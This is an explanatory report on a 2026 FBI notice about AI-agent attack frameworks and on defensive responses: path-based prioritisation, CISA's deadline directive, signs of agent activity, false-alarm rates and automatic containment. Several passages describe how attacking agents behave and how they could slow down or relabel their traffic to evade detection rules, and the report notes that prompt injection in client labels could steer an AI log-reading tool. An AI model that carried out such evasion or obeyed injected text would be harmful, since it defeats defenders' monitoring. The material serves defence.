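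The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST maintains, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. The estimate covers attacks anywhere in the world, so the wholesaler can't tell from a high score whether an attacker can reach its copy of the software or what the attacker would gain. EPSS is also trained on past attacks, which may be a worse guide if agents start using flaws that people ignored.

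Some teams instead repair flaws that have published attack code. VulnCheck (2026) found such code for more than 10,000 of the flaws numbered in 2025, but attackers had exploited only about 1% of that year's flaws by the end of the year. That is about 480 flaws, using CVE.ICU's total of 48,150. A team following this rule would have had to repair at least 20 flaws for each one that attackers used. Published attack code increased that year partly because of AI-generated code, much of which was fake or didn't work.

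Any ranking of published flaws will come too late for some of them. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 23% of the newly listed flaws on or before the day they were published.

These figures measure how well a list matches attacks, not whether organizations that follow it suffer fewer break-ins. The FBI gives no measurement of whether its own method reduces break-ins. It bases its argument on how the attacks work and on the fact that all three rankings miss most misconfigurations.

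CVSS, KEV and EPSS are organized around CVE numbers, which generally identify flaws in products that many people use. An account with too many permissions has no CVE number, and neither does a password that a contractor left in the code of a county's booking form. Patching wouldn't have stopped Storm-0940 either, which signed in with ConnectWise's stolen credentials.

### A worked example

Suppose the furniture wholesaler has two weaknesses. A test server runs software with a flaw scored 9.8, but the server is on an isolated network and contains only made-up orders. The company's own developers also introduced a fault in its new supplier portal. When the portal receives a malformed request, it returns an error message that includes an access token. The token's account should only have access to delivery dates, but it can also read the customer database. A list sorted by CVSS score puts the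 test server at the top and omits the portal.

An attack path is a chain of weaknesses and permissions leading from an entry point to something valuable. The path through the portal has four steps, with illustrative probabilities:

1. An agent finds the portal and examines it closely (90%).
2. It triggers the error and recognizes the token (50%).
3. The token works for the attacker (80%).
4. The agent finds the customer data and copies it before anyone intervenes (75%).

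Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance of the whole path is 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 27%.

To reach customer data through the test server, an attacker must get into the company's internal network (10%), cross into the isolated one (10%), exploit the flaw (95%) and find a way from there to the data (5%). Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 0.05% chance of success, even though the flaw is the most severe one and the easiest step to complete.

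| Single repair | What changes | Risk to customer data afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.0% |
| Patch the test server | Its path closes | 27.0% |
| Make the token expire after 15 minutes | Step 3 falls from 80% to 70% | 23.6% |
| Remove the token from error messages | Step 2 falls from 50% to 5% | 2.7% |
| Limit the account to delivery dates | Step 4 falls from 75% to 2% | 0.7% |

Patching the test server lowers the risk by too little to show in the table. Making tokens expire helps little because the portal supplies a new one every time the agent triggers the error. Limiting the account helps most because a stolen token then reveals only when some sofas will be delivered.

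The probabilities of the steps multiply, so the most useful repair is the one that reduces its own step by the largest proportion. Cutting step 4 from 75% to 2% divides the total by almost 38, while cutting step 2 from 50% to 5% divides it by 10. The order of those two repairs depends on the guessed probabilities. If the limited account still left a 10% chance of reaching customer data, the total would be 3.6%, and removing the token from the error message would be the better repair. The test server would come last either way.

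Several paths may also pass through one point. Suppose a contractor left another copy of the token in public code, where an agent has a 10% chance of finding it. The total risk rises to about 30%. Repairing the error message would lower it only to about 8%, because the copy in public code would still work, but limiting the account would lower it to 0.8%. Defenders call such a shared point a choke point, and repairing it also protects against leaks that nobody has found yet.

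These repairs have a practical advantage over patches too. The wholesaler can change an account's permissions itself, without waiting for a software supplier.

### What CISA requires of federal agencies

CISA had already moved away from plain severity scores. Its Binding Operational Directive 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, sets deadlines for federal civilian agencies to fix software flaws. In its November alert about attack frameworks, CISA recommended that other organizations use the directive to set priorities.

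CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step of exploiting it, and whether success gives partial or total control. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates responses to software flaws, lists the 16 combinations in *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*.

| Flaw and system | Partial control, not automatable | Total control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, automatable |
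|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, internal | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, public | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, internal | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, with check |
| In KEV, public | 14 days | 3 days, with check | 3 days | 3 days, with check |

The check is a "forensic triage", an examination of the system for signs that an attacker has already got in. Patching a flaw doesn't remove an attacker who has already used it. The table also shows that agencies have 14 days for a KEV flaw that allows total control if the system is internal and attackers can't automate the exploit. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) incorrectly gives three days for every KEV flaw that allows total control.

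Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarizes the accompanying implementation guidance, which sets a schedule for the three days. Within two hours of CISA adding a flaw to the catalog, an agency should determine whether the strictest deadline applies. By the end of the first day, it should also have saved any evidence that would be lost if the machine were switched off, and installed critical patches. Analysis follows on the second day and a report on the third.

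Agencies had to meet the deadlines by 7 December 2026, two days after the FBI's notice. The directive excludes national security systems and some military and intelligence systems, and it binds contractors only through their contracts. Many cloud companies face similar rules from FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP (2026) set the same date, with a grace period until 7 March 2027 for companies with a corrective plan.

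Under the directive, an agency with the wholesaler's test server would have 60 days to fix the 9.8 flaw if attackers could automate it but hadn't yet used it. If the server were public, the agency would have three days. This difference is sensible and agrees with the FBI's advice, because any path from the Internet starts with an exposed system.

Unlike ranking weaknesses by where they lead, the directive's four questions don't cover where an attacker could go next from the system. Three of the answers come from CVE records, so the portal's leaked token, which has no CVE record, would have no deadline. An agency could therefore meet every deadline and still have the 27% path.

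The directive also lets agencies postpone repairs that may matter in an attack chain. According to CyberScoop, CISA found that 1% of the flaws at one large agency fell into the three-day group, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Postponing these repairs frees staff for urgent work, but the postponed flaws include some that give an attacker total control of an internal machine. An AI agent already inside the network could use one as its next step.

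CISA's short list of urgent work relies on judgments about which exploits are "automatable", and those judgments may not last. CERT/CC's definition of the term covers the steps from surveying a target to exploiting it, and AI agents are extending what attackers can automate. FedRAMP requires cloud companies to assume that an exploit is automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't. If agencies applied that assumption to every flaw in CISA's table, nothing could wait for the next upgrade, and the 60% would be due within 60 days.

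CISA also hasn't made all those judgments. According to the directive, the agency publishes them for "every CVE ID", but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, put its coverage at 45.8% in June. Agencies would have to assess the rest themselves or buy assessments, which VulnCheck sells.

Others doubted that agencies could meet the deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA and now works for the security company runZero, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also objected that the guidance doesn't address flaws that have no patch or that attackers use before CISA lists them.

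Wiley's first objection has a partial answer. Inside Privacy explains that the deadline changes when the facts change, so an agency that takes a system off the Internet gets more time. FedRAMP similarly lets a cloud company reduce a flaw's danger until attackers can no longer reach it or automate its exploitation, instead of fully repairing it. Both rules reward breaking the attacker's path, as the FBI recommends.

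### Letting software look for the paths

A person can trace the wholesaler's four-step path on paper, but a company with 5,000 accounts and 300 applications may have millions of combinations, and each new employee or application adds more. The FBI therefore recommends automated testing to find "logical privilege-escalation routes" before attackers do.

Such a route can consist entirely of permissions that work as designed. For example, suppose a help-desk employee can reset a backup operator's password, the backup operator can restore any server, and one server stores administrators' credentials. An intruder in the help-desk employee's account can use those permissions to reach the credentials. A scanner that looks for unpatched software would not detect this route.

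One kind of testing software reads the settings without attacking anything. It records which accounts can control which others, maps these links, and searches for chains that end at valuable data. This is fairly safe, but some of the chains won't work in practice, perhaps because a firewall blocks a step. Another kind, often built on the same sort of AI agents that attackers use, carries out the steps to show which chains work.

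Frequent testing matters because settings change all the time. If a new path appears at a random moment, a yearly test leaves it undiscovered for six months on average. A weekly test that can detect it reduces the average to three and a half days.

Active testing can cause some of the damage it is meant to prevent. An agent that tries passwords may lock out hundreds of employees, because the defense that stopped most of Storm-0940's guesses also works against testers. An agent checking whether it has permission to delete a file may actually delete it. An agent might also use a working credential to enter a supplier's system, where the wholesaler has no right to test anything. If the agent uses an outside company's model, that company also receives details of the network's weaknesses.

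The wholesaler could begin with the map, then run active tests on a copy of its systems with invented data. On the real systems, it could limit the agent to a fixed list of machines, forbid changes, allow two password attempts per account, and have someone ready to stop the test. These limits leave some paths untested that an attacker could still try, but the company learns more than it did from an annual test while keeping the warehouse running.

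The results need protection too, because a current map of every route to the customer data, perhaps with working credentials, would save an intruder most of the work.

Frequent tests can also make attacks harder to spot. The FBI reports that attackers' traffic may contain labels such as "authorized" and "security-scan", and staff who are used to seeing genuine tests may let it through. They need to check the activity against a schedule and the tester's known accounts instead of trusting the labels.

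### When the map is wrong

Ranking by path requires knowing the paths, and no organization has a complete map of them. The inventory may omit an application, or a supplier may have access that nobody wrote down. The wholesaler's estimate of 0.05% for the test server holds only while the server is isolated. Suppose a developer connects it to the Internet for a weekend demonstration and copies real orders onto it, along with a password for the main database. Anyone can now reach the server, exploiting the flaw works 95% of the time, and the password leads to the customer data in perhaps 60% of cases. The risk rises from 0.05% to 57%, more than twice that of the portal.

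A severe flaw on a public system needs prompt repair even if the map shows no path beyond it. The attacks on OpenEMR began within a day, which is less time than many organizations would need to trace what an attacker could reach from a system. The map may also be missing a connection that an attacker could use. Prompt repair is consistent with the FBI's warning, because the agency objects to "simply" working down a list but doesn't tell anyone to stop using one.

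When a company doesn't know what a machine connects to, its weaknesses' severity scores are a useful substitute for that knowledge. The scores become less useful as the company maps more of its connections. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends setting priorities by evidence of exploitation, the system's exposure and the effect on the business, which requires less information than a full map.

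CISA's table gives the wholesaler workable deadlines for fixing known flaws in the software it buys, starting with public systems. The path method adds what the table misses, including permissions, leaked credentials and faults the company introduced itself. A small company can use this method without mapping everything. It can start from the customer database, list every account that can read it, and ask which of those an outsider could plausibly obtain. That might take an afternoon, and it would have found the portal's token account.

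## How can defenders detect and contain an attack that moves faster than they do?

Organizations can't close every attack path, so they also have to detect and stop intrusions in progress. AI agents are often easy to detect but hard to stop in time. According to the FBI's November alert, ARTEX produces a lot of noisy traffic that may set off alarms, but its speed leaves defenders little time to coordinate a response.

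### The signs of an AI agent

The FBI's December notice lists several signs of AI-driven attacks. The agents send bursts of requests, often to several programming interfaces in quick succession. They use credentials they have just found, and when a request fails, they rapidly change it and try again. ARTEX attackers may also create accounts within seconds, number their files in sequence, or leave the word "artex" in file names and user agents, the text programs send to identify themselves to servers.

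A burst of requests is weak evidence by itself, because ordinary software also works quickly. The furniture wholesaler's backup program makes thousands of requests every night. The response to a failed request is stronger evidence. A badly configured program tends to repeat the same request for hours, while an agent reads the error message and sends something different a few seconds later.

The use of a newly found credential can be even stronger evidence. Suppose a visitor downloads a file containing a password from the wholesaler's old portal, and forty seconds later someone uses that password to sign in to the cloud storage account. There are few innocent explanations, but the company will see the connection only if it compares the portal's logs with the cloud provider's. It can also plant a decoy password that opens nothing and that no employee has a reason to use. An agent that tries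 every credential it finds will reveal its presence when it tries the decoy.

Client labels are much less reliable, because whoever runs the program can set the label to any text and the server can't verify it. The FBI says attackers may change their labels after surveying a target, sometimes to text that includes a copied domain name or a word such as "authorized". A search for "artex" is therefore most likely to match an attacker's earliest requests. A match deserves investigation, although it could come from a tester the company hired. Finding no match shows very little, since the attacker may have changed the label or used another framework.

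Behavior is harder to disguise than a label because the attacker has to give up some speed, but attackers may accept that. If an operator made the agents wait ten minutes between steps, a thirty-step intrusion would take about five hours, but the agents could still run it against two hundred companies at once. Zorz notes that these tools trade stealth for speed "for now", so rules that detect only speed may stop working.

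### Checking the 102 addresses

The FBI published its 102 network addresses without saying when attackers used each one. It tells organizations to treat them as a historical record and compare them with current evidence.

Blocking a reassigned address can do harm without any benefit. If the attacker has already moved on and a delivery company now uses the address to send tracking updates, the block only stops the wholesaler from receiving them.

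The wholesaler should instead search its logs for activity from the address. If someone used it to try passwords on forty accounts in October, the company needs to find out whether any of them worked. If it first appeared last week and has sent only delivery updates, the company can leave it alone. The search requires old logs. When the FBI published its list, a company that keeps logs for thirty days could look back only to 5 November, so it would have had no record of October.

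### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large company handles a million sessions a day (a session is one visitor's continuous series of requests), and one of them is hostile. Its detection rule catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000, which produces about 100 false alarms a day. The chance that an alarm is real is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 100), or about 0.9%. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alarm, the false ones take nearly 17 hours a day.

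The company could add a second rule based on a different sign, such as the use of newly found credentials. Suppose this rule catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. Alone, it is worse than the first rule, but the two together are much better, provided their mistakes are independent.

| The alarm sounds when | Attacks caught | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real |
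|---|---|---|---|
| The first rule flags a session | 95% | 100 | 0.9% |
| The second rule flags a session | 90% | 1,000 | 0.09% |
| Either rule flags it | 99.5% | 1,100 | 0.09% |
| Both rules flag it | 85.5% | 0.1 | 90% |

If the company requires both rules to agree, it gets only one false alarm every ten days but misses more attacks. It could respond immediately when both rules agree and have staff review alarms from a single rule during the day.

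Real signals are rarely independent. A supplier might upgrade its software and replace its credentials on the same morning, triggering both rules. If one in ten of the first rule's false alarms also triggered the second, the company would get ten false alarms a day and only 8% of its alarms would be real. The share of real alarms also falls when attacks are rarer. With one hostile session a month instead of one a day, only 22% of the alarms would be real, even if the two rules were independent.

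### A Sunday night at the wholesaler

The wholesaler has nobody watching its systems at night. Suppose AI agents begin probing them at 1 a.m. on a Sunday and, unless stopped, will gain privileged access three hours later, as in the fastest attacks Microsoft reported. The alarm sends a message to an employee at home, who takes 20 minutes to wake up and log in and another 45 to work out what is happening. The employee then spends an hour reaching the manager who can approve taking the order system offline. Disconnecting it takes another 15 minutes.

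The table shows how long after the start of the attack the company contains it. The delays are invented. In one case the alarm sounds 45 minutes into the attack, when the agents are still probing. In the other it sounds after two and a quarter hours, when they first use a stolen password.

| Response | Alarm after 45 minutes | Alarm after 2 hours 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Employee needs a manager's permission | 3 h 5 min | 4 h 35 min |
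| Employee has permission in advance | 2 h 5 min | 3 h 35 min |
| Software acts within a minute | 46 min | 2 h 16 min |

If the employee has to wait for permission, the company responds five minutes too late even with the early alarm. Giving the employee permission in advance solves that problem, but after a late alarm only the automatic response is in time. The hour spent finding a manager is realistic, according to Florian Roth of Nextron Systems. Zorz quotes him as saying that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour.

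### Automatic containment

The FBI wants software to carry out "core containment actions", such as revoking compromised credentials and isolating affected systems. Security staff then review what happened and decide whether to do more.

Changing a password may not lock an attacker out, because a program that has already signed in often has a token that keeps working. The company also has to cancel the token, then look for anything the attacker created with it. In ARTEX attacks, agents have added credentials to existing applications and created new administrator accounts, either of which could let an attacker back in after the company changes the original password.

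Security software typically isolates a computer by blocking all its network connections except the one the security team uses. The machine keeps running, so staff can examine it remotely and reconnect it quickly if the alarm was false.

CISA gives people a larger role by telling organizations to designate authorized users who can perform "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) summarizes the advice as a call for advance authorization.

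The main difference is who starts containment. Under CISA's advice, a person decides the alarm is real and acts without asking anyone else. This eliminates the hour spent looking for a manager, but the wholesaler still needs 65 minutes to wake the employee and investigate. The FBI's approach removes those delays too, but it means acting on some alarms that nobody has checked. The two can work together, because the FBI recommends automation only for core actions and CISA doesn't require a person to start every one.

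### Which actions to automate

A company can decide what to automate by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *D* the damage that containment would prevent and *C* the cost of containment when the alarm is false. Acting on the alarm is better than ignoring it when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose containment would prevent $100,000 of damage. Isolating an employee's laptop by mistake costs $50 in lost work, while taking the order system offline by mistake costs $20,000. If an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, the expected benefit of acting is $1,000. That justifies isolating the laptop, at an expected cost of about $50, but not taking the order system offline, at an expected cost of $19,800. If two signals agree and the chance rises to 90%, the expected benefit rises to $90,000 and the expected cost of taking the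 order system offline falls to $2,000.

This calculation compares acting with doing nothing. If someone is awake and can check the alarm in ten minutes, waiting may be better than either. The wholesaler might therefore combine the agencies' advice like this:

| Containment action | Who starts it | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel one login session | Software | Someone has to sign in again |
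| Isolate a laptop | Software | One person loses some work |
| Suspend the backup program's account | Software, with an employee checking afterwards | The company may miss a night's backup |
| Take the order system offline | Employee on call, without further permission | Sales stop |
| Disconnect the warehouse | Operations manager | Deliveries stop |

The software that carries out these actions should follow fixed rules rather than a language model's judgment. An AI tool that reads logs also reads text the attacker chose, including client labels, which could contain a prompt injection. If that tool also isolated machines, it would arguably break the FBI's rule on human validation, even though the same notice calls for automatic containment. The wholesaler can avoid this conflict by using an AI tool to summarize alarms for staff and a conventional program to isolate machines.

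### The Countershift campaign

Five days before its December notice, the FBI launched Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help organizations prepare for faster attacks. It runs until 1 March 2027. *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) reports that the campaign focuses on how quickly attackers gain control and how organizations can contain an intrusion without interrupting essential services. It involves all 55 FBI field offices and experts from CISA and the National Security Agency, according to *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026).

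The campaign pairs six changes in the threat with six responses. gHale (2026), in *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace*, lists them for operators of industrial systems:

| Change | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Attackers use automated tools to break in faster | Decide in advance who can act in an emergency, confirm after a warning that every affected system is protected, and cut off access through stolen accounts |
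| Attackers steal the keys that software uses | Know what each key can reach and how to shut it off |
| Attackers hide malicious code in trusted companies' updates | Check updates before installing them, and be ready to remove a harmful one quickly |
| Organizations connect AI tools to their data faster than they secure them | Use AI for defense, limit what it can do, and require a person's approval for important decisions |
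| Attackers pose as job applicants, employees or vendors | Confirm who people are before giving them access |
| An attack or outage can disable the systems needed for recovery | Prepare to run essential services during an outage, and check that systems are clean before restarting them |

The first response in the FBI's campaign, "Defend at machine speed", starts with people deciding who has authority. This makes the campaign closer to CISA's advice than the December notice is. *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026) also emphasizes the need to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services.

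The third response conflicts somewhat with the pressure to install security updates within days. A company can reduce the conflict by installing an update on a few unimportant machines first, then on the rest a day later if nothing goes wrong. For a flaw that attackers are already using on a public system, even one day may be too long.

The FBI also wants victims to contact it sooner. Many do so only after the attack, according to Sanders. *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Brett Leatherman, head of the bureau's Cyber Division, as saying that early reports let it warn others sooner. This is a good argument when one group attacks hundreds of organizations at once, because the first victim's report could help those the attackers haven't yet breached. The warning helps only if it goes out while the attackers are still using the same servers.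 The December notice covers campaigns going back to October, so some of its addresses may have been two months old when the FBI published them.

### Logs, rehearsals and evidence

An intruder with an administrator's powers can delete the logs on a machine, so CISA recommends sending copies to a separate system that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. With all the logs in one place, defenders can also connect events on different systems, such as the download from the wholesaler's portal and the cloud sign-in forty seconds later.

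CISA suggests looking for disabled security tools as well as bursts of activity. If a computer's security software stops reporting, it may have crashed, or an attacker may have switched it off. CISA also recommends examining outgoing traffic, because the attack software may connect to outside services while exploiting a flaw or copying data. The wholesaler's order system normally exchanges small messages with a bank and a delivery company, so a 40-gigabyte transfer to an unfamiliar address at 3 a.m. would be worth stopping even if nobody knew how the intruder got in.

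The agency wants organizations to write response plans and rehearse them regularly. Its suggested scenarios include an attack on a public-facing system, stolen identities, misuse of a programming interface's permissions, and leaked credentials. A tabletop discussion can show that two managers each thought the other had authority over the order system, but testing whether the commands work requires running them. The wholesaler could suspend the backup program's account on a quiet afternoon, see what stops, and time the restoration.

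At least one rehearsal should start at night without warning, because the delays in the Sunday example may not appear during working hours. Staff also need a way to communicate without company email, since ARTEX agents target mailboxes and an intruder might be reading messages about the response.

Responding too quickly can destroy evidence. Switching off a computer erases its memory, which may contain the attacker's programs or keys, and deleting a cloud machine may erase everything on it. CISA tells organizations to practice collecting memory, disk images, files and the diagnostic bundles that network equipment produces. An automatic response can help if it isolates a machine, then copies its disk and memory before anyone repairs it. The copies can show whether the attacker took data and which other credentials the company needs to replace.

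### Does automatic response work?

The most direct evidence comes from the FBI's November alert, which says endpoint protection software blocked all four methods AI agents used to try to reach a network's login servers. Such software can act without waiting for a person, so this supports the case for automatic defenses. But the FBI doesn't say how many attempts there were or whether the attackers found another route. Blocking one action is also a smaller step than isolating a whole machine, and less likely to interrupt legitimate work.

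Agents also look for computers without such software, so an organization that protects 95% of its machines may find intruders on the other 5%.

In the Storm-0940 campaign, automatic lockouts helped defeat the group's password guessing but couldn't stop it from using stolen application credentials the next day. ConnectWise shut down several services two days after that. Those two days include the time the company took to discover the problem and the time it took to act, so they don't show which was slower.

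Other organizations have also recently reduced service to contain an incident. The College Board, which runs the SAT university entrance exam, limited its services while it investigated a breach, and a Treasury bureau took systems offline. Otto writes that these breaches and one at the CIA "have all been linked" to ARTEX, but does not say who linked them.

CISA's alert gives no detection or containment times, and the FBI's record of blocked attempts has no comparison group. The case for automatic containment therefore rests mainly on comparing how long attacks take with how long defenders take to respond. That comparison is persuasive for attacks that take a few hours, but it doesn't show how often an automatic system would recognize an attack or how much disruption its mistakes would cause.

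Britain's NCSC is less optimistic about defenders' use of AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a warning from Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow as automated defenses struggled to keep pace. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Chismon cites the security researcher Halvar Flake, who observed that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. If an attacker's agent crashes a server, the attacker may lose one target among hundreds, but a defender whose agent does the same has caused an outage and has to explain it to colleagues. Chismon still thinks defenders can do much to make AI useful. Preapproved containment removes one political obstacle because the organization agrees on the response before an attack.

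### When containment causes the damage

Attackers can use automatic defenses to lock out an organization's own staff. Suppose the wholesaler locks an account after five wrong passwords. An attacker who knows the usernames of all 80 employees could lock everyone out with 400 wrong guesses. At the peak rate Microsoft reported for Storm-0940, 2,900 failed logins a minute, that would take about eight seconds.

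The wholesaler can make this harder by slowing down repeated guesses from an unfamiliar device without locking the account everywhere, so employees can keep working on computers they have used before. It also needs an emergency administrator account that the automatic rules can't disable. Because that account would be valuable to an attacker, its password should stay offline, and any use of it should set off an alarm.

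An intruder might also provoke a shutdown deliberately. Someone who controls a warehouse computer could send suspicious traffic from it through the order system to try to make the software isolate that system too. The company can require evidence from the order system itself before the software isolates it, and limit the software to isolating, say, five machines an hour. An attacker could use up that allowance with decoys, so the software should immediately wake someone with the authority to isolate more machines when it reaches the limit. Eighty-person companies can rarely staff that role every night, which is one reason some practitioners want small organizations to share monitoring.

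Hospitals have more to lose from a false alarm. If software isolates the server that stores patients' records, doctors may not be able to see a patient's allergies or prescriptions. The hospital could instead cut the server's connection to the Internet but leave its internal connections working. This helps keep data from leaving, but an intruder on another hospital computer could still reach the server. Someone has to weigh those risks when an alarm comes, and since a hospital has staff on duty all night, it can give one of them that authority. It can also keep a recent read-only copy of the records to use while the main server is offline.

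A small water plant may have nobody there at night. If its pumps can run safely under local control, the safest automatic response is usually to cut the remote connection and leave them running. The operator can test this in a rehearsal. If the plant runs safely by itself for six hours and someone can drive there in forty minutes, software can cut the connection without waiting for approval. If the pumps need remote instructions every half hour, the software should call the operator and leave the connection open until the plant has a safer way to run by itself.

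## How did the security press and practitioners respond?

The FBI published its December notice on a Saturday, and the articles that appeared that weekend mostly restated it. Security specialists had already said a good deal about AI attack frameworks in response to the FBI's November alert, CISA's alert or the Countershift campaign. Zurier interviewed five practitioners for SC Media, a trade publication, and published their views on 2 December, three days before the notice. Their arguments are still relevant to it because the agencies' documents give much of the same advice.

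### The first weekend's coverage

Four early articles gave different accounts of the same notice. Skinner wrote for Newsweek and Constantin for The Next Web.

| Source | What it led with | How it described the automation | Missing details it pointed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hacker News | "Autonomous" AI frameworks attacking governments and critical infrastructure | Tools automate steps, but people direct them | Victims and number of incidents |
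| CircleID | Criminals automating attacks on governments and companies | Faster work at "nearly every stage" | Country responsible and agencies attacked |
| Skinner | AI making it easier to break in and steal data | "Limited human involvement" | Agencies attacked, culprits and arrests |
| Constantin | "Autonomous AI tools" attacking governments and critical infrastructure | Automation of "every step" | Victims |

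The FBI wrote that attackers use AI to streamline "multiple phases" of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft. CircleID wrote "nearly every stage" and The Next Web wrote "every step", both stronger claims than the FBI made. The Hacker News put "autonomous" in its headline but explained in its second paragraph that people still direct the attacks.

CircleID is the most useful of the four for someone who has to act on the notice, because most of its short article covers the recommendations. Newsweek, writing for the general public, connected the notice to recent technology outages and fears that AI could break Internet encryption. The encryption problem is separate because the attacks the FBI describes rely on exposed systems and stolen credentials. Newsweek's outside expert, Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had spoken to the magazine earlier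 and gave general advice, such as using unique passwords.

By Sunday, smaller sites were publishing their own versions. ThreatRoundup condensed The Hacker News' article and wrote in its headline that humans "still aim" the attack kits. In *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government*, Faisal (2026) described attacks running "almost entirely on autopilot" and used the subheading "Without a Human in the Loop". Both articles rely on the same FBI notice, so they add no further support for its claims.

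### Is the government late?

Harry Thomas, co-founder and chief technology officer of Frenos, told Zurier that he welcomed CISA's alert and Countershift but thought "we're late". If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, he wants the fourth to hear about it in time to act, and to learn what to look for, what to do first and whom to call. Frenos sells security assessments for industrial networks, so it may gain from greater concern about them, but the warnings he wants would come from the FBI.

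The dates support Thomas's complaint about public warnings. CrowdStrike described an ARTEX campaign on 7 October and Microsoft described another on 21 October, but the FBI didn't publish its first alert until 13 November. The FBI traces misuse back to August, but it may have learned of the earliest cases only later, and it may have warned some targets privately.

Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's Cyber Division had given a more general warning in March. CyberScoop's *FBI says even in an AI-powered world, security basics still matter* reports that he said criminals and governments were using AI to their advantage, but the way to defend against them remained the same. His advice was sound, but he couldn't have warned anyone to look for ARTEX, which didn't appear until July.

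The FBI's September 2026 cyber strategy sets a goal close to the one Thomas describes. The bureau plans to use automated sharing to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying partners "from days to hours, and from hours to minutes". It also promises to notify targeted organizations directly. These are plans, so they don't show that anyone received a faster warning this autumn.

Faster warnings could make a large difference in a long campaign. Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organizations in eleven days, or about 18 a day. If the attacks were evenly spread, about 180 of them would have come after a warning issued one day into the campaign, and about 70 after a warning issued a week in. A warning 37 days later would have come after all of them. The calculation assumes that someone recognized the campaign on its first day and that recipients acted immediately.

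Faster warnings also depend on victims reporting attacks early. Brett Leatherman of the FBI worries that companies share too little, and according to CyberScoop, he thinks they misunderstand how the bureau uses incident data. The strategy includes an assurance that the FBI pursues "the actor, not the victim" and collects only information about the crime.

### Advisories as weather reports

John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Zurier that the government is doing exactly what it should. He compared its role to a weather station's, because it tells organizations what kinds of attack they face and how to protect themselves. Strand's businesses sell penetration testing and security training, and warnings like these tend to increase demand for both.

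The comparison works well in one respect, because a county can switch off an old portal without knowing which agencies the attackers broke into, just as people can prepare for a storm without knowing whose roof it has already damaged. But a weather forecast also gives a place and a probability, and the FBI's notice gives neither. Countershift has a similar gap, since Otto points out that the FBI's announcement cited the three-hour intrusions without saying how common they were.

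Strand also thinks some organizations may dislike the warnings because they might later have to answer for how they responded. A company that leaves a forgotten portal online after three federal alerts will find it harder to tell customers that nobody could have foreseen the attack. It is reasonable to hold a company with a security team accountable in this way, but less fair to do the same to a village water system whose only IT employee has other duties.

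### Who answers at 2 a.m.?

Thomas and ColorTokens' federal chief technology officer, Louis Eichenbaum, want the government to pay for help that small operators can share. Thomas describes an employee at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. He wants federal money for round-the-clock monitoring, regional responders who understand industrial systems, and training for the people who know how each plant runs.

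Eichenbaum makes a similar case for rural hospitals, which may have few IT staff and nobody watching alerts overnight. He adds that they need detection rules for the tools they already own, and exercises that test whether essential services can continue during a breach. ColorTokens sells software that divides networks into protected zones. Public spending on small operators' security would probably bring customers to both men's companies, though neither man proposes that the government buy his company's product.

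Small utilities could reduce the cost of round-the-clock coverage by sharing analysts. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after holidays and illness. If each costs $120,000 a year, the service costs $600,000. That is far more than most small utilities can afford, but fifty of them sharing the service would pay $12,000 each.

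A shared service is weak against automated attacks because they can reach many members on the same night. If a campaign set off alarms at ten of the fifty utilities and the analyst needed 45 minutes to investigate each one, the last investigation would finish seven and a half hours later, long after the quickest documented attackers would have gained privileged access. The service would need extra staff on call or software that contains the simplest cases automatically. It would also need each utility to list what can safely be disconnected. Eichenbaum praised Countershift for telling organizations to decide in advance who has authority to act.

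Federal agencies already offer some of what the two men want. Countershift is open to small businesses and local police as well as large companies, according to Sanders. In its strategy, the FBI promises a coordinator for industrial systems in every field office and says it can send specialists within hours of a significant incident, which partly answers Thomas's request for regional responders. But such help starts only after someone notices the attack, and none of Countershift's six recommended responses provides money or a person to watch alarms overnight. The campaign also ends on 1 March, whereas monitoring is a permanent expense. The complaint about small operators is therefore the strongest of those Zurier collected.

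### Hire people or automate?

Strand advises organizations to "staff up now". He expects demand and pay for experienced security workers to rise sharply over the next few months, and hopes employers will also create entry-level jobs for recent graduates. Roy Katmor, chief executive of Orchid Security, welcomes the agencies' advice but says it won't close the gap on its own, and that companies can't counter autonomous attacks simply by hiring.

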